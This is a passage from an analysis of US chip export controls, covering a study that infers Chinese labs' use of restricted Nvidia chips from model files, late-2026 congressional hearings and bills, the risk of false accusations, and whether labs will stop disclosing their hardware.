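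Restricted chips have probably reached China in very large numbers, but evidence from the labs can't confirm the total. The chips used for the five runs in DePue's study would account for about 1% of that total, and they may never have been in China.

### What Washington and Nvidia did in late 2026

DePue published the study on 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of an affair with Alice Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and US authorities suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Megaspeed has faced investigations into whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November.

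BIS announced its remote-access rule on 15 November. DePue's study probably did not prompt it, since officials are unlikely to have written such a detailed rule in the three days after the study appeared, and Wiley's lawyers call the rule "long-awaited". BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

When Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was right to distinguish evading from violating, since renting chips remotely could evade the purpose of the controls without violating them. He then called both chip diversion and remote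 access by Chinese developers unacceptable.

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". A year earlier, Nvidia had called the report of smuggling for DeepSeek far-fetched. Huang's statement is strong evidence that smuggling happens, because it was against his company's interest, but he didn't link the smuggling to any particular lab. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public by saying Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company didn't want them to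 look at some of the boxes.

Nvidia has created new compliance posts and a system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang said helps to locate its chips. Location is the hardest thing to establish from papers and weights, so such a system could be more useful for enforcement than any amount of work on model files. It would work only if smugglers couldn't switch it off, and outsiders would need Nvidia's data to check the results. Nanos and colleagues also cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

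Congress was considering broader laws. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly. This would go further than the November rule, which applies only when somebody exports or transfers chips. A law would also be harder for a later administration to reverse.

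On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. The bill included three measures on chips, and the House was due to consider it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Senate committee had also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

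### The cost of false accusations

An analyst who misreads a model file can publish a correction, but if a government blacklists a company because of that mistake, the company can lose suppliers and customers long before anyone notices the error.

Misidentifying the chip is the smaller risk. DePue's 24 correct readings are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%. At that rate, a regulator who screened 100 models would get about a dozen wrong. Results like V4-Flash's, with hundreds of exactly matching rows, are much less likely to be wrong.

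The larger risk is assuming that a company that used a chip must have smuggled it. If two of the four companies in the study rented their Blackwells lawfully, a regulator who treated all evidence of Blackwell use as proof of smuggling would wrongly accuse half of them, even if the study identified every chip correctly.

Access to classified material doesn't always settle such questions either. Occhino reports that US officials, who have this access, disagree about the former Megaspeed executive. The FBI's assessment is that US intelligence doesn't show she is a Chinese intelligence officer or asset, while some officials see her contact with China's security ministry as a sign of cooperation. China denies the allegations.

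Some of the companies harmed face no accusations. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Many of those operators probably signed their contracts when BIS's published position was that renting out computing time needed no licence.

A trace of Blackwell chip use is enough evidence for a regulator to request invoices from a lab or the company it rents from, but not to impose a penalty.

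### Will labs stop publishing?

If governments punish labs for what they publish, labs can leave the chip out of the paper, create a model's starting weights on an ordinary processor so that they carry no trace of the AI chip, or keep the weights closed. The first two take almost no effort. Enforcement based on published material also falls hardest on the most open labs, since a company that releases neither weights nor details leaves investigators very little evidence.

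DeepSeek's V3 report gave the model's pre-training hardware in full, but the V4 report, one major version later, leaves it out. The omission shows that a lab can withhold this information and still release a leading open model. It isn't evidence that enforcement caused the change, because it came before the events of November 2026 and DeepSeek may have had commercial reasons.

The loss would affect every side of the debate. Gupta and colleagues want the US government to keep monitoring Chinese papers, code and weights whatever it decides about export controls. Their benchmark proposal would be much harder to carry out if the best models were closed. Supporters of tighter enforcement would lose much of their evidence that the controls hold labs back.

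They can reply that analysts can measure silence too, by recording how often each lab named its chips in the past and looking for a sudden change. Suppose a lab named its chips in 80% of its reports and then left them out of three in a row. If its disclosure habits hadn't changed, the chance of three omissions in a row would be under 1% (0.2³). Analysts can do the same with weights. DePue's method might read most Chinese models before November 2026 but hardly any a year later, while still reading most models from other countries. In that case, Chinese labs would almost certainly be hiding the trace.

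The reply is right that a change like this would be noticeable, but knowing that a lab is hiding something doesn't show which chip it used. Silence also becomes less informative as more labs stop naming their chips. In the earlier example, silence raised the chance that a lab had used unlawful chips from 20% to 38%. If fear of punishment kept 90% of law-abiding labs silent instead of 40%, the chance would rise only to 22% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)). For silence to remain a useful clue, labs with lawful chips need a reason to keep naming them. BIS could provide one by promising not to open a case based on a disclosure alone.
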